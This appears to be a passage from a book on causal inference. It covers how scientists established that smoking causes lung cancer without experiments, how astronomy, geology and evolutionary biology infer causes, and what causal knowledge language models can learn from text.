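Even a trial's average effect may not apply to other people. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs whose two halves followed almost the same protocol. One half compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and the other compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two halves differed at the start, and results differed between the halves even among those taking lumiracoxib.

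If the populations differ only in how common certain groups are, an analyst can use the adjustment formula again, weighting each group's effect in the trial by that group's share of the new population.

In a trial of the harmful drug, survival would rise by 0.30 among patients with hypertension and fall by 0.29 among the rest. If 60% of patients in another town have hypertension, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.29, or about +0.06, so the drug seems to help there.

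This is correct if hypertension is more common in the new town because more patients there are naturally resistant. But if a salty diet is the cause, and still only a quarter of patients are resistant, the true effect remains −0.15. The analyst cannot tell which explanation is right from the trial and a count of hypertension in the new town, without knowing why the populations differ and which mechanisms they share.

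Drug companies make such an assumption when they test whether two versions of a medicine deliver the same amount of drug to the blood. They usually test healthy young volunteers, although many of the eventual patients are old and frail. The amounts in the blood would be quite different in those patients, so the companies assume only that the ratio between the two versions stays the same. Because the trial included no frail patients, this assumption has to rest on what is known about how bodies absorb drugs.

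## How was smoking shown to cause lung cancer?

A randomised trial would have shown whether smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody could run one. *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) describes such a trial, which would forbid a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and make another thousand, picked at random, smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made randomisation standard in farming experiments, became the best-known critic of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers had to answer him mostly with passive observation.

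### Patients and doctors

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Cigarette smoking had increased, but so had car exhaust and dust from tarred roads, and doctors had become better at diagnosing the disease. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex, age group and, where possible, hospital. This is a case-control study, in which researchers start from the outcome and look back for causes.

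Among the men, 0.3% of the cancer patients had never smoked regularly, compared with 4.2% of the comparison patients. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients. Because lung cancer is rare, this means that smokers' risk of the disease was also roughly 14 times that of non-smokers, provided the comparison patients smoked about as much as the general population. But the figure of 14 is very imprecise, because only two of the 649 men with cancer had never smoked regularly.

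The interviewers usually knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Hospital errors made it possible to check for this, because the interviewers saw 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking histories they recorded for these patients resembled those of the other patients without the disease.

Asking people about smoking before they fall ill avoids this problem. Researchers asked male British doctors about their smoking habits in 1951 and followed the 34,439 who replied for 50 years. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) gives the death rates below, adjusted for age and year. The last column combines 13 cancers for which earlier evidence of a link with smoking was sparse or inconsistent.

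| | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Deaths from 13 other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 17 | 66 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 69 | 61 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 131 | 69 |
| 15–24 a day | 234 | 66 |
| 25 or more a day | 415 | 50 |

If smokers were simply frailer than other people, the last column should rise too.

### Fisher's objections

Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer went together. But he said that without randomisation, the studies could not rule out that early cancer caused smoking, or that something else caused both. He had read that 19 studies agreed with Doll and Hill, and he dismissed them as repetitions of the same kind of evidence. He was right about the logic, because more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

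Doll and Hill had argued that their patients took up smoking before they had symptoms. Fisher replied that a pre-cancerous condition involving slight inflammation exists for years before symptoms appear. He argued that people often reach for a cigarette when something mildly irritates them, so the inflammation might lead them to smoke.

Fisher thought a common cause was more likely, and suggested genes. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among German twins, smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 identical pairs but in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on identical twins who had grown up apart. Their habits differed in only 4 of 27 pairs, compared with 5 of 26 pairs who had grown up together. This was good evidence that genes influence smoking. Fisher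 had no comparable evidence that the same genes caused lung cancer, only the general point that genes affect cancer in mice.

R. A. Fisher's most awkward objection used Doll and Hill's own data. If smoke causes cancer by touching the lining of the lungs, inhaling should raise the risk. But 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Heavy smokers were more likely to inhale and more likely to get cancer, so the cancer patients should have included a higher share of inhalers even if inhaling had no effect.

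*Inhaling* (Fisher, 1959) compares inhalers and non-inhalers in Doll and Hill's study who smoked similar amounts. If cancer had been equally common in both groups, about 445 of the inhalers would have had it. The actual number was 399, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Fisher argued that anyone who inferred from the study that cigarettes cause cancer should also infer that inhaling prevents it.

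Later data mostly removed this puzzle. An expert committee reviewed them in *Cancer*, a chapter of its 1964 report to the US Surgeon General. Four other case-control studies had found more lung cancer among inhalers, although in two of them the gap narrowed among heavier smokers. The committee could not explain the narrowing, but suggested that a more objective measure of inhaling might provide an explanation.

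### Who gets into a study?

The statistician Joseph Berkson objected to how the studies selected people. If smoking and lung cancer both make admission to hospital more likely, admission is a collider, and a study of hospital patients can find a link that doesn't exist in the population. For example, if smokers with lung cancer went to hospital more often than non-smokers with lung cancer, smokers would be overrepresented among the lung cancer patients there. But Berkson conceded that nearly all lung cancer patients go to hospital, which means this bias could only be small. Using other patients for comparison probably made the link look weaker than it was, because smoking is also linked to some of their diseases.

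Selection could also distort studies that followed people over time, if the non-smokers who joined were unusually healthy. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes the reply that an initial difference in health should fade, so the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should converge. In one large American study, however, smokers' lung cancer death rate was 9.9 times that of non-smokers after three years and 12.0 times after six.

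### Nine times as common

A hidden common cause was harder to rule out. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959, calculated how common it would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that a hidden factor multiplies everyone's risk of lung cancer by b. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers. If the risk without the factor is r, then

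smokers' risk = r(1 + (b − 1)p₁)

non-smokers' risk = r(1 + (b − 1)p₀).

The ratio of these risks is

RR = (1 + (b − 1)p₁) / (1 + (b − 1)p₀).

Without the two 1s, this would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than one brings it closer to one, so RR is less than p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold risk entirely, the factor must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It must also multiply the risk by more than nine, because smokers' risk cannot exceed br and non-smokers' risk cannot be below r.

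In realistic cases, the gene would have to differ even more in frequency between smokers and non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had a gene that multiplied the risk by 20, about 87% of smokers would need to have it, which is 17 times the percentage among non-smokers. Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues put heavy smokers' risk at 60 times that of non-smokers. A gene that explained this would have to be more than 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

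The argument holds only if the ninefold ratio did not result from biased selection or bad records. It also rules out only the possibility that another factor explains the whole ratio. A factor three times as common among smokers could still account for up to a threefold risk, and smoking would then be less dangerous than it appeared.

The algebra does not rule out such a factor. The argument persuaded people because anyone who objected that "something else might explain this" now had to name a very specific kind of factor, and nobody could suggest one. A factor so closely tied to smoking should also have been easy to notice.

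### What a gene would also have to explain

A gene that met Cornfield's condition would still have to explain why lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, in many countries at once. Human genes do not change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this evidence from time trends is what defeated Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. A gene that made people sensitive to some new exposure other than tobacco could still explain the rise, but only if that exposure had spread along with cigarettes.

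Fisher attributed the increase in lung cancer to better diagnosis and the growth of cities. He also pointed out that women's smoking had increased far more than men's over 50 years, while lung cancer had increased faster among men. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, gives the standard answer that smoking takes decades to cause cancer. The risk rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since someone started smoking, so it is 16 to 32 times as high after 40 years as after 20. Cigarettes became common among men around the First World War and among women about 30 years later, so few women in the 1950s had smoked for decades.

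If that is right, women's risk should have caught up later. The Scientist's *Smoking cessation* reports a comparison of British patients in 1950 and 1990. The estimated risk of dying from lung cancer by age 75 rose from 6% to 16% among male smokers and from 1% to 10% among female smokers.

The gene hypothesis also did not easily explain why former smokers had less lung cancer than people who kept smoking, or why the difference grew with time since they stopped. The committee conceded in *Cancer* that the ability to stop might itself be genetic. But for the hypothesis to hold, there would then have to be genes that make people smoke, let some of them stop, and protect those people from cancer. Pipe and cigar smoking were more closely linked to cancers of the mouth and larynx than to lung cancer, and explaining that would require another set of genes.

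When pathologists examined the airways of people who had died, they rarely found certain abnormal cells in non-smokers. They found more in people who had smoked more, and the most in people who had died of lung cancer. Former smokers had fewer than current smokers but more than non-smokers. Similar cell changes preceded cancer in animals that researchers had exposed to chemicals from tobacco smoke. Tobacco tar also caused cancer in animals, but attempts to cause lung cancer in them with tar or smoke had failed, except possibly in dogs.

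Someone could still devise a model, like the earlier deck of cards, in which smoking is harmless and every observation fits. But the causal hypothesis explained the dose, the timing, the benefits of stopping and the abnormal cells with one mechanism, while the rival hypothesis needed a new assumption for almost every finding. Zwahlen compares the reasoning of Cornfield and colleagues to an informal use of Bayes' law, in which they asked how probable each kind of evidence was under each hypothesis.

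### The committee's verdict and Hill's list

By 1964 the committee had 29 case-control studies and seven that followed people over time. In the second group, smokers' death rate from lung cancer was on average 10.8 times that of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee wrote that "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship", and that the decision was a matter of judgement. It considered five things:

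- whether different kinds of study agreed (consistency)
- how large the ratio of risks was (strength)
- how closely the exposure was tied to this particular disease (specificity)
- whether the exposure came first (time order)
- whether the link fitted what else was known about the disease (coherence).

It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

Hill published a similar list in 1965, keeping all five and adding risk that rises with dose, biological plausibility, experimental evidence and analogy with known causes. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* stresses that he did not intend them as hard rules. Hill partly agreed with Fisher about consistency, saying that repeating the same form of study does not always add much. He gave more weight to similar results from different methods.

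These lists can't replace assumptions, because a strong enough confounder can produce a large, consistent association that rises with dose. They also work less well for smaller effects. Smokers' death rate from coronary heart disease was only 1.6 to 1.8 times that of non-smokers, and a hidden factor less than twice as common among smokers as among non-smokers might have explained the difference. The committee thought the remaining cases somewhat more likely to reflect other causes that often accompany smoking. Doctors now accept that smoking causes heart disease too, so caution about a small ratio, though reasonable, can delay a correct conclusion.

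### Later tests of the gene hypothesis

Identical twins who differ in smoking offer a direct test, because a gene they share cannot explain why only one of them gets cancer. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* cites a 1996 study that found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked. Twins can still differ in other ways, and comparing them does not by itself rule out early disease as a cause of smoking.

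Fisher was partly right about genes. In 2008, geneticists linked common variants on chromosome 15, near genes for nicotine receptors, to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, so even two copies have much less than the ninefold effect that Cornfield's condition requires.

It is harder to tell whether such variants cause cancer only because they make people smoke more. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that if researchers measure smoking badly, some of the gene's effect through smoking will look like a direct effect. *Familial Lung Cancer* describes evidence from families for a rare gene that acts together with smoking, which would make both causes.

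Researchers could not assign people to smoke, so they tested the effect of helping smokers stop. The Lung Health Study randomly assigned about 5,900 smokers with early lung disease to either an intensive programme to help them stop or ordinary care. After five years, 22% of the programme group had stopped and stayed off cigarettes, compared with 5% of the ordinary-care group. After about 14 years, the programme group's overall death rate was 15% lower. Genes cannot explain that difference, because the groups were chosen at random. But the difference in lung cancer deaths alone was too small to rule out chance.

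### How passive was it?

I think smoking was shown to cause lung cancer mainly through passive observation. Doll and Hill reached the right conclusion in 1950, when the only known carcinogen in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and the strongest replies to Fisher came from death rates and smoking histories. Laboratory work made the conclusion more believable by showing that tobacco tar could cause cancer. Rejecting the gene hypothesis also required knowing how slowly human genes change, which no survey of smokers could have revealed.

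Existing records showed parallel trends in lung cancer deaths and tobacco sales, but Doll and Hill considered these no more than suggestive. They had to decide what information was missing and send interviewers to ask patients for it. Hospital notes described one patient as a non-smoker, but he told the interviewer that he had smoked very heavily until a few years before.

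## How do astronomy, geology and evolutionary biology establish causes?

Astronomers cannot move a planet, and nobody can rerun Earth's history without the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. Even so, scientists are as sure that gravity holds the planets in their orbits, that continents move and that people and chimpanzees share ancestors as they are that smoking causes lung cancer. Most of the evidence came from passive observation, but experiments contributed more than it first appears.

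### From orbits to a force

According to Smith's *Closing the Loop*, astronomers had seven ways to calculate a planet's position by 1680. All seven used ellipses and differed mainly in how the planet's speed changes along its orbit. In Johannes Kepler's version, a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Each method was accurate to about five arcminutes, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, so the observations could not show which was right.

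Isaac Newton asked what force would produce such orbits, and relied on inferences that tolerate small errors. He proved that if a planet sweeps out nearly equal areas in equal times, the force on it points very nearly at the Sun. He did not infer the strength of the force from the ellipse, because a nearly elliptical orbit doesn't imply a force that nearly follows an inverse-square law, weakening with the square of the distance. Instead, he used the fact that the orbits hardly turn. Suppose the force weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, gives Newton's result for nearly circular orbits. Between one farthest point from the Sun and the next, the planet travels through an angle of

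360° / √(1 − δ).

If δ is 0, this is exactly one circuit, and the orbit does not turn. If δ were 0.01, the farthest point would shift by 1.8 degrees on every circuit, and the Earth's orbit would turn halfway round in a century. Real orbits turn far more slowly, so the power must be extremely close to 2.

Newton then tested whether this force is the same one that makes stones fall. The Moon curves from a straight line towards the Earth by about 4.9 metres in a minute. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so an inverse-square force would be 60², or 3,600, times as strong at the ground. Distance fallen grows with the square of time, so a stone at the ground should fall the same 4.9 metres in one second, as pendulum experiments had shown it does.

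Newton admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity, and wrote "I frame no hypotheses". But one law fitted the motions of the planets, Jupiter's moons and the comets, which are at many different distances from the bodies they orbit. This natural variation partly substituted for changing the distance in an experiment, and the law gives the force on a planet even at distances where no planet has ever been.

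### A planet that existed and one that did not

Newton treated his law as exact, so any steady difference between a calculated orbit and the real one had to come from a physical source that the calculation left out. Smith argues that for two centuries astronomers mainly tested the theory by looking for these sources. A proposed source also had to have other effects that people could check. When astronomers included it in the calculation, they usually found smaller discrepancies and then looked for the sources of those.

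By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by about two arcminutes. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this deviation. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within one degree of it. But Le Verrier had put the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun and given it about twice its actual mass. A heavier, more distant planet pulls on Uranus in much the same way as a lighter, closer one, so the data fixed Neptune's direction much better than its distance or mass.

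Mercury's orbit also differs from what the known planets can explain. It turns about 43 arcseconds more per century than they can account for (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). Le Verrier reported the problem in 1859 and again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported a planet crossing the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but never found it.

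Another suggestion was that gravity does not quite follow an inverse-square law. By Newton's formula, an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. But it would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and by the early 1900s astronomers knew the Moon's motion well enough to rule that out. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds a century without new matter.

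Astronomers had to check what else each explanation implied to learn that a new planet accounted for the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit and a new theory of gravity accounted for the one in Mercury's. They could not have learned this from the two discrepancies alone. Smith points out that the earlier discoveries about the solar system still held after the theory changed. For example, Neptune still pulls on Uranus, although Einstein describes the pull differently.

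Astronomers come closer to an experiment when they can compare many similar objects. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt reported on 25 stars that brighten and fade regularly, and found that the brighter ones had longer cycles. All 25 were in the Small Magellanic Cloud, so distance was roughly constant, as it would be in a controlled experiment, and the stars that looked brighter really were brighter. But as Cleland (2002) notes in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, an astronomer who suspects that another condition matters cannot add or remove it. She can only look for stars that happen to differ in that respect.

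### Stripes on the sea floor

In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. This explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and why their rocks and fossils match. The rival theory held that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled and that its crust moved only up and down. It explained less, but nobody knew of anything that could push a continent sideways, and most geologists rejected drift.

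In 1960 Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Three years later, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test this. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses at irregular intervals. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have magnetic stripes parallel to each ridge, with the same pattern on both sides.

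The idea also predicts the widths of the stripes. The three most recent reversals were about 0.78, 0.99 and 1.07 million years ago. If the seafloor on each side of a ridge moves away from it at 1 centimetre a year, the first three boundaries should be 7.8, 9.9 and 10.7 kilometres from the ridge. Faster spreading would produce wider stripes in the same proportions. Surveys found this pattern on both sides of ridges in several oceans.

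The irregular timing of the reversals makes this evidence strong. They start in the Earth's core and do not depend on how fast a ridge spreads, so they mark the new rock much as an experimenter might mark it with dye at random times. A shrinking Earth does not explain why the same irregular sequence appears on both sides of a ridge. Cleland notes that wide acceptance came only a few years later, when plate tectonics explained how the crust could move.

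Geologists insisted on a mechanism for continental drift, although physicists had accepted gravity without one. One likely reason is that Wegener's theory was less precise. He could explain why coastlines match, but he had no result as exact as Newton's calculation that the Moon falls 4.9 metres towards the Earth in one minute.

### What killed the dinosaurs?

Luis and Walter Alvarez arrived at the impact hypothesis by accident, while trying to work out how quickly a thin layer of clay had formed at the end of the age of dinosaurs. They measured the clay's iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, and in 1980 reported about 10 parts per billion, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. Asteroids contain much more iridium than the crust, but the Earth's mantle does too, so volcanoes were another possible source.

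Shocked quartz, which has microscopic damage from extreme pressure, persuaded most geologists that the source was an asteroid. Cleland reports that such quartz is otherwise found only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Geologists later identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. They had agreed that failing to find a crater would be only weak evidence against an impact, since geological activity could have destroyed it.

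Several traces can be much stronger evidence than one. If iridium, shocked quartz and droplets of once-molten rock were each ten times as probable after an impact as after eruptions, finding all three would multiply the odds in favour of an impact by 1,000. This assumes that the traces are independent under each hypothesis. For example, eruptions that produced one trace would have to be no more likely than other eruptions to produce the rest.

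But these traces only show that an asteroid hit the Earth, and the extinction might have had another cause. At first, researchers could not tell from the fossil record whether the extinctions happened within a few years or were spread over 10,000 to 500,000 years. Peter Ward's detailed study of ammonites, shelled sea animals that left far more fossils than dinosaurs did, helped to show that the extinctions were sudden and worldwide. Huge volcanic eruptions in India overlapped with the extinctions, and some researchers think the eruptions contributed. Whether the dinosaurs would have survived the asteroid without the eruptions is a counterfactual question about a single event that nobody can repeat.

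### Does the past leave enough traces?

Cleland argues that historical science is not inferior to experimental science, because past events usually leave more traces than anyone needs to infer them. When a ball breaks a window, a few pieces of glass are enough to show what happened, and hiding the event would require removing every piece. Predicting the future is harder. For example, a short circuit may start a fire, but only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts it out. Experimenters therefore have to control many conditions, while historical scientists can look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do.

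The philosopher Derek Turner replied in 2005 that natural processes often destroy the traces that would settle a question. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which seemed lost for ever. But in 2010 researchers found fossilised packets of pigment in the feathers of the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx*. In living birds, the shape of these packets varies with colour, and the fossils suggested that the dinosaur's tail had reddish-brown stripes.

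The discovery refutes the example but not the general point, since most dinosaurs left no feathers to examine. It also shows that it is hard to know which traces are lost, because new knowledge can turn an unreadable mark into evidence. Turner (2013) adds in *Historical geology* that much research on the past does not involve looking for a smoking gun. Currie (2020) objects in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* that focusing on lost traces describes the problem poorly, because so much depends on how scientists produce, store and manage their data.

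Cleland accepts that traces fade and that some events may leave none. A smoking gun also favours a hypothesis only over the rivals that people have thought of. One of her examples, in 2002, was an even larger extinction about 252 million years ago. She wrote that a growing number of scientists attributed it to an asteroid, partly because of carbon molecules that seemed to contain gas from space. Other laboratories failed to reproduce that finding, and most researchers now attribute the extinction to volcanic eruptions in Siberia.

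She was more cautious about a meteorite from Mars. About a quarter of its tiny magnetite crystals had a shape and purity known only from bacteria. One research team called them a smoking gun for life. Most scientists wanted a second trace equally hard to explain without life, and they had not found one after years of study.

Even a complete set of traces would mainly show that something happened, but not how many species a smaller asteroid would have killed.

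### Shared ancestors

In a causal diagram, a shared ancestor is a common cause of similarities between species. The main rival explanation is that similar ways of life produced the same trait separately. Suppose that a trait arises in a line of descent with probability p and then persists. Two species both have it with probability p if they share an ancestor and p² if they have separate origins, so a shared ancestor makes the similarity 1/p times as probable. That ratio is only about 1.1 for a streamlined body in fast swimmers, where p might be 0.9, but it is 1,000 for a useless quirk with a p of 0.001.

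For this reason, Charles Darwin thought that adaptive similarities were "almost valueless" as evidence of shared ancestry. Sober and Steel (2015) conclude in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* that his view is reasonable for some adaptive similarities but not others. One example of a useless similarity is that humans, other apes and monkeys all have a broken copy of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C.

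The pattern of similarities among species is also evidence of common descent. When a line of descent splits, each branch passes its later changes only to its own descendants, which produces groups within groups. All apes are primates, for example, and all primates are mammals.

Geography helps separate similarities due to ancestry from those due to environment. Darwin noted that the Galápagos and Cape Verde islands have similar climates and volcanic soils, but that Galápagos animals resemble those of South America and Cape Verde animals resemble those of Africa. If the environment explained these similarities, the two island groups should have had similar animals. In *Statistical evidence for common ancestry*, Baum and colleagues (2016) formally tested common ancestry in primates, using anatomy, molecules, geography and fossils. They overwhelmingly rejected both the hypothesis that each species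 had a separate origin and the hypothesis that each family did. One of their methods corrected for similarities due to ecology.

Biologists have also used evolutionary theory to predict where fossils will be found. Fish with fleshy fins appear in rocks about 385 million years old, and the oldest known skeletons with legs were about 20 million years younger. Neil Shubin and his colleagues therefore searched stream deposits of intermediate age in Arctic Canada. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and wrist-like bones in its fins. But in 2010 other researchers reported footprints in Poland that were about 390 million years old. If four-legged animals made them, legs evolved before the period Shubin's team searched, and *Tiktaalik* lived too late to be the ancestor of four-legged animals. As with Neptune, the successful prediction did not show that every assumption behind it was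 correct.

### A formal test and its critics

In 2010 the biochemist Douglas Theobald tested whether all known life shares an ancestor. According to Scientific American's *The Proof Is in the Proteins*, he compared 23 proteins found in all three main divisions of life. The data were at least 10^2,860 times as probable under the best model with a single ancestor as under the best model with several.

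Koonin and Wolf (2010) objected in *The common ancestry of life* that the test only detects similarity. They made 100 sets of artificial proteins by choosing each building block at random, using the frequencies found at the corresponding position in real proteins. The sequences in each set were similar but had no shared ancestor, yet the test favoured common ancestry in every set.

Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, replied that for real proteins the pattern of groups within groups matters more than similarity. He compared four kinds of model, giving higher scores to those that made the real data more probable.

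| Model | Score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| One ancestor, with groups within groups | −126,713 |
| Two separate origins (best version) | −133,602 |
| One ancestor, with all lines splitting at once | −148,883 |
| Similarity only, as in the artificial proteins | −151,145 |

The last two models allow for similarity but not for groups within groups, and they did worse than separate origins. This is good evidence against the claim that similarity alone produced the result, but it doesn't show that the test can recognise unrelated proteins that have become similar. In *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, de Oliveira Martins and Posada (2016) simulated unrelated sequences, and the test wrongly favoured a common ancestor more than 97% of the time. They concluded that nobody should trust the test unless convergence, the separate evolution of similar proteins, has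 already been ruled out. In *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012) found that aligning the sequences beforehand also biases the test, which even favoured a common ancestor for two apparently unrelated gene families.

The enormous factor therefore measures how poorly one particular rival hypothesis fit the data. These critics all accept that the evidence for common ancestry is overwhelming. Koonin and Wolf reject convergence on biochemical grounds. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, at least two unrelated proteins do the same job. With several solutions available, separate origins would almost never produce the same one for more than 100 different proteins.

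### What these sciences borrowed from experiments

Newton depended only slightly on his pendulum experiments, since carefully timing falling fruit might have worked instead. But no observation of orbits could have revealed the mass of the Sun, because orbits depend only on mass multiplied by the gravitational constant, G. If G were twice as large and every mass half as large, every planet would move exactly as it does now. In the language of causal inference, only the product of G and mass is identifiable from orbits.

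In 1798 Henry Cavendish separated them by measuring the pull between lead balls. He found that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, close to the modern figure of 5.51. About 20 years earlier, measurements of how far a Scottish mountain pulled a plumb line sideways had given about 4.5, but that calculation needed an estimate of the rock's density. G is still hard to measure. The Debrief reports that a recent repeat of a French experiment gave a value that differed from the original by 0.0235%.

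Astronomers used a similar method to learn what stars are made of. The spectrum of sunlight contains thousands of dark lines, and in the 1810s Joseph von Fraunhofer mapped hundreds of them without knowing what caused them. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen heated elements in a flame and showed that each has its own set of lines. Without such experiments, astronomers could have sorted stars by their lines but could not have known which lines came from iron.

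Astronomers attributed a line in sunlight that matched nothing in the catalogue to a new element, helium, and a chemist isolated it on Earth in 1895. They also attributed green lines from glowing clouds of gas to a new element, nebulium, but in 1927 Ira Bowen showed that the lines came from oxygen in gas far thinner than any in a laboratory.

Geologists relied on experiments to date rocks in years. Fossils and rock layers show the order of events, but to convert that order into years, physicists had to measure how fast radioactive elements decay and check that heat and pressure hardly change the rate. Astronomers can also see some evidence of decay. A few months after a star exploded in 1987, its light began to halve about every 77 days, the half-life of cobalt-56. An observer who had never studied radioactivity could have measured this rate, but would have had little reason to connect it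 with the age of a rock.

Laboratory results can also weaken evidence from observation. Almost all life uses the same genetic code, and many biologists thought this showed a single origin because the code seemed arbitrary. But Theobald describes experiments in which some amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, bound to the pieces of code that stand for them. If chemistry favours certain codes, forms of life that arose separately might have developed similar ones. He says it is unclear how much this weakens the argument for a single origin.

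Much of this history could have been worked out without any experiments. Astronomers could still know the shapes of the orbits and that the force weakens with the square of distance, and geologists could see that the stripes match on both sides of a ridge. Biologists would still have the order of the fossils, the way species fall into groups within groups, and the animals of the Galápagos. The biggest losses would be masses, dates in years, the composition of stars and many of the mechanisms. Darwin used pigeon breeding to show how much selection can change an animal, and Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance by crossing peas. Someone who had only watched wild animals could still have concluded that species share ancestors, but would have found it much harder to explain how they came to differ.

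## What causal knowledge can be learned from text?

Gregor Mendel had to cross peas to work out the rules of inheritance, but anyone who reads his paper can learn them without growing any. A language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, is in the same position as that reader. Its training is passive because it doesn't intervene in the world, but many of the sentences it learns from describe the results of other people's interventions.

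### A record of other people's experiments

Suppose a library contains the hospital records of the harmful drug. Those records fit models in which 25%, 44% or 74% of patients survive if everyone takes it. Someone then adds a sentence reporting that when a coin flip decided who got the drug, 25% of the treated and 40% of the untreated survived. Anyone who believes the sentence can conclude that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average.

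This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which concerns what records of treatment and survival imply without further causal assumptions. The assumptions the theorem requires can themselves appear in the data, which Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call a "loop hole" in *Causal Parrots*. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes. In a simple version, half of all countries are rich, and only rich countries eat a lot of chocolate or win many prizes. Two separate coin flips decide whether a rich country eats a lot of chocolate and whether it wins many prizes. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Someone with only the consumption and prize figures couldn't rule out that chocolate helps countries win. Someone who has also read that wealth drives both, and that chocolate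 has no effect on prizes, can work out that making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share winning many prizes at a quarter.

The reader still has to assume that people wrote the sentence because it is true. This is a causal assumption about how texts come to exist, and the text alone cannot confirm it, because a library of consistent forgeries would contain the same words. The assumption is often easier to believe than one about hidden confounders, especially when rival laboratories report the same result. But a model also learns the honest mistakes that texts contain.

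### Repeating, comparing and word order

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives a correct causal answer only when its training text contained that causal fact. They call such models "causal parrots". They concede that the full conjecture would be extremely difficult to test, because it would require tracing the facts in the training data. In their own tests, which are now dated, GPT-3 correctly answered 45% of 20 simple questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, but the questions may have been in its training data.

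In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that language models learn by something close to the experimental method, comparing cases that differ in one respect. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", changing "German" to "French" changes the last word to "chien", while changing "word" to "token" changes nothing. If a model's predictions don't reflect which changes matter, it will predict some sentences badly, and training will correct it. This requires enough variation in the text. Pietsch accepts that if "dog", "German" and "word" all change at once, there is no way to tell which change mattered.

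It also requires that nothing else relevant differs between the cases, and here the comparison with experiments fails. In the hospital records, changing "got the drug" to "did not get the drug" lowers the chance that the next word is "survived" from 0.74 to 0.32. A model that learned this would predict the records perfectly but be wrong about the drug's effect, because no record mentions resistance. Pietsch thinks the success of language models justifies the assumption in hindsight, but predicting the records successfully would not justify it here.

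But if the library also contains the trial, the same training rewards a model for predicting 0.25 after "a coin flip assigned the drug" and 0.74 after "the doctor prescribed the drug". Learning to predict text about both observations and interventions therefore includes learning how their results differ.

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that language models are built around word order. A model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas in a causal diagram each variable's probability depends only on its direct causes. In "because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", the model uses the rain to predict the walking, even though the rain is irrelevant once we know the ground is wet.

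This shows that nothing in the training method forces a model to represent causes, but it doesn't rule out that a model could. As Wu and colleagues note, any probability distribution over text can be broken into predictions of each word from the words before it, including one in which the rain makes no difference once the ground is wet. With enough examples, a model could learn to ignore the rain in that case.

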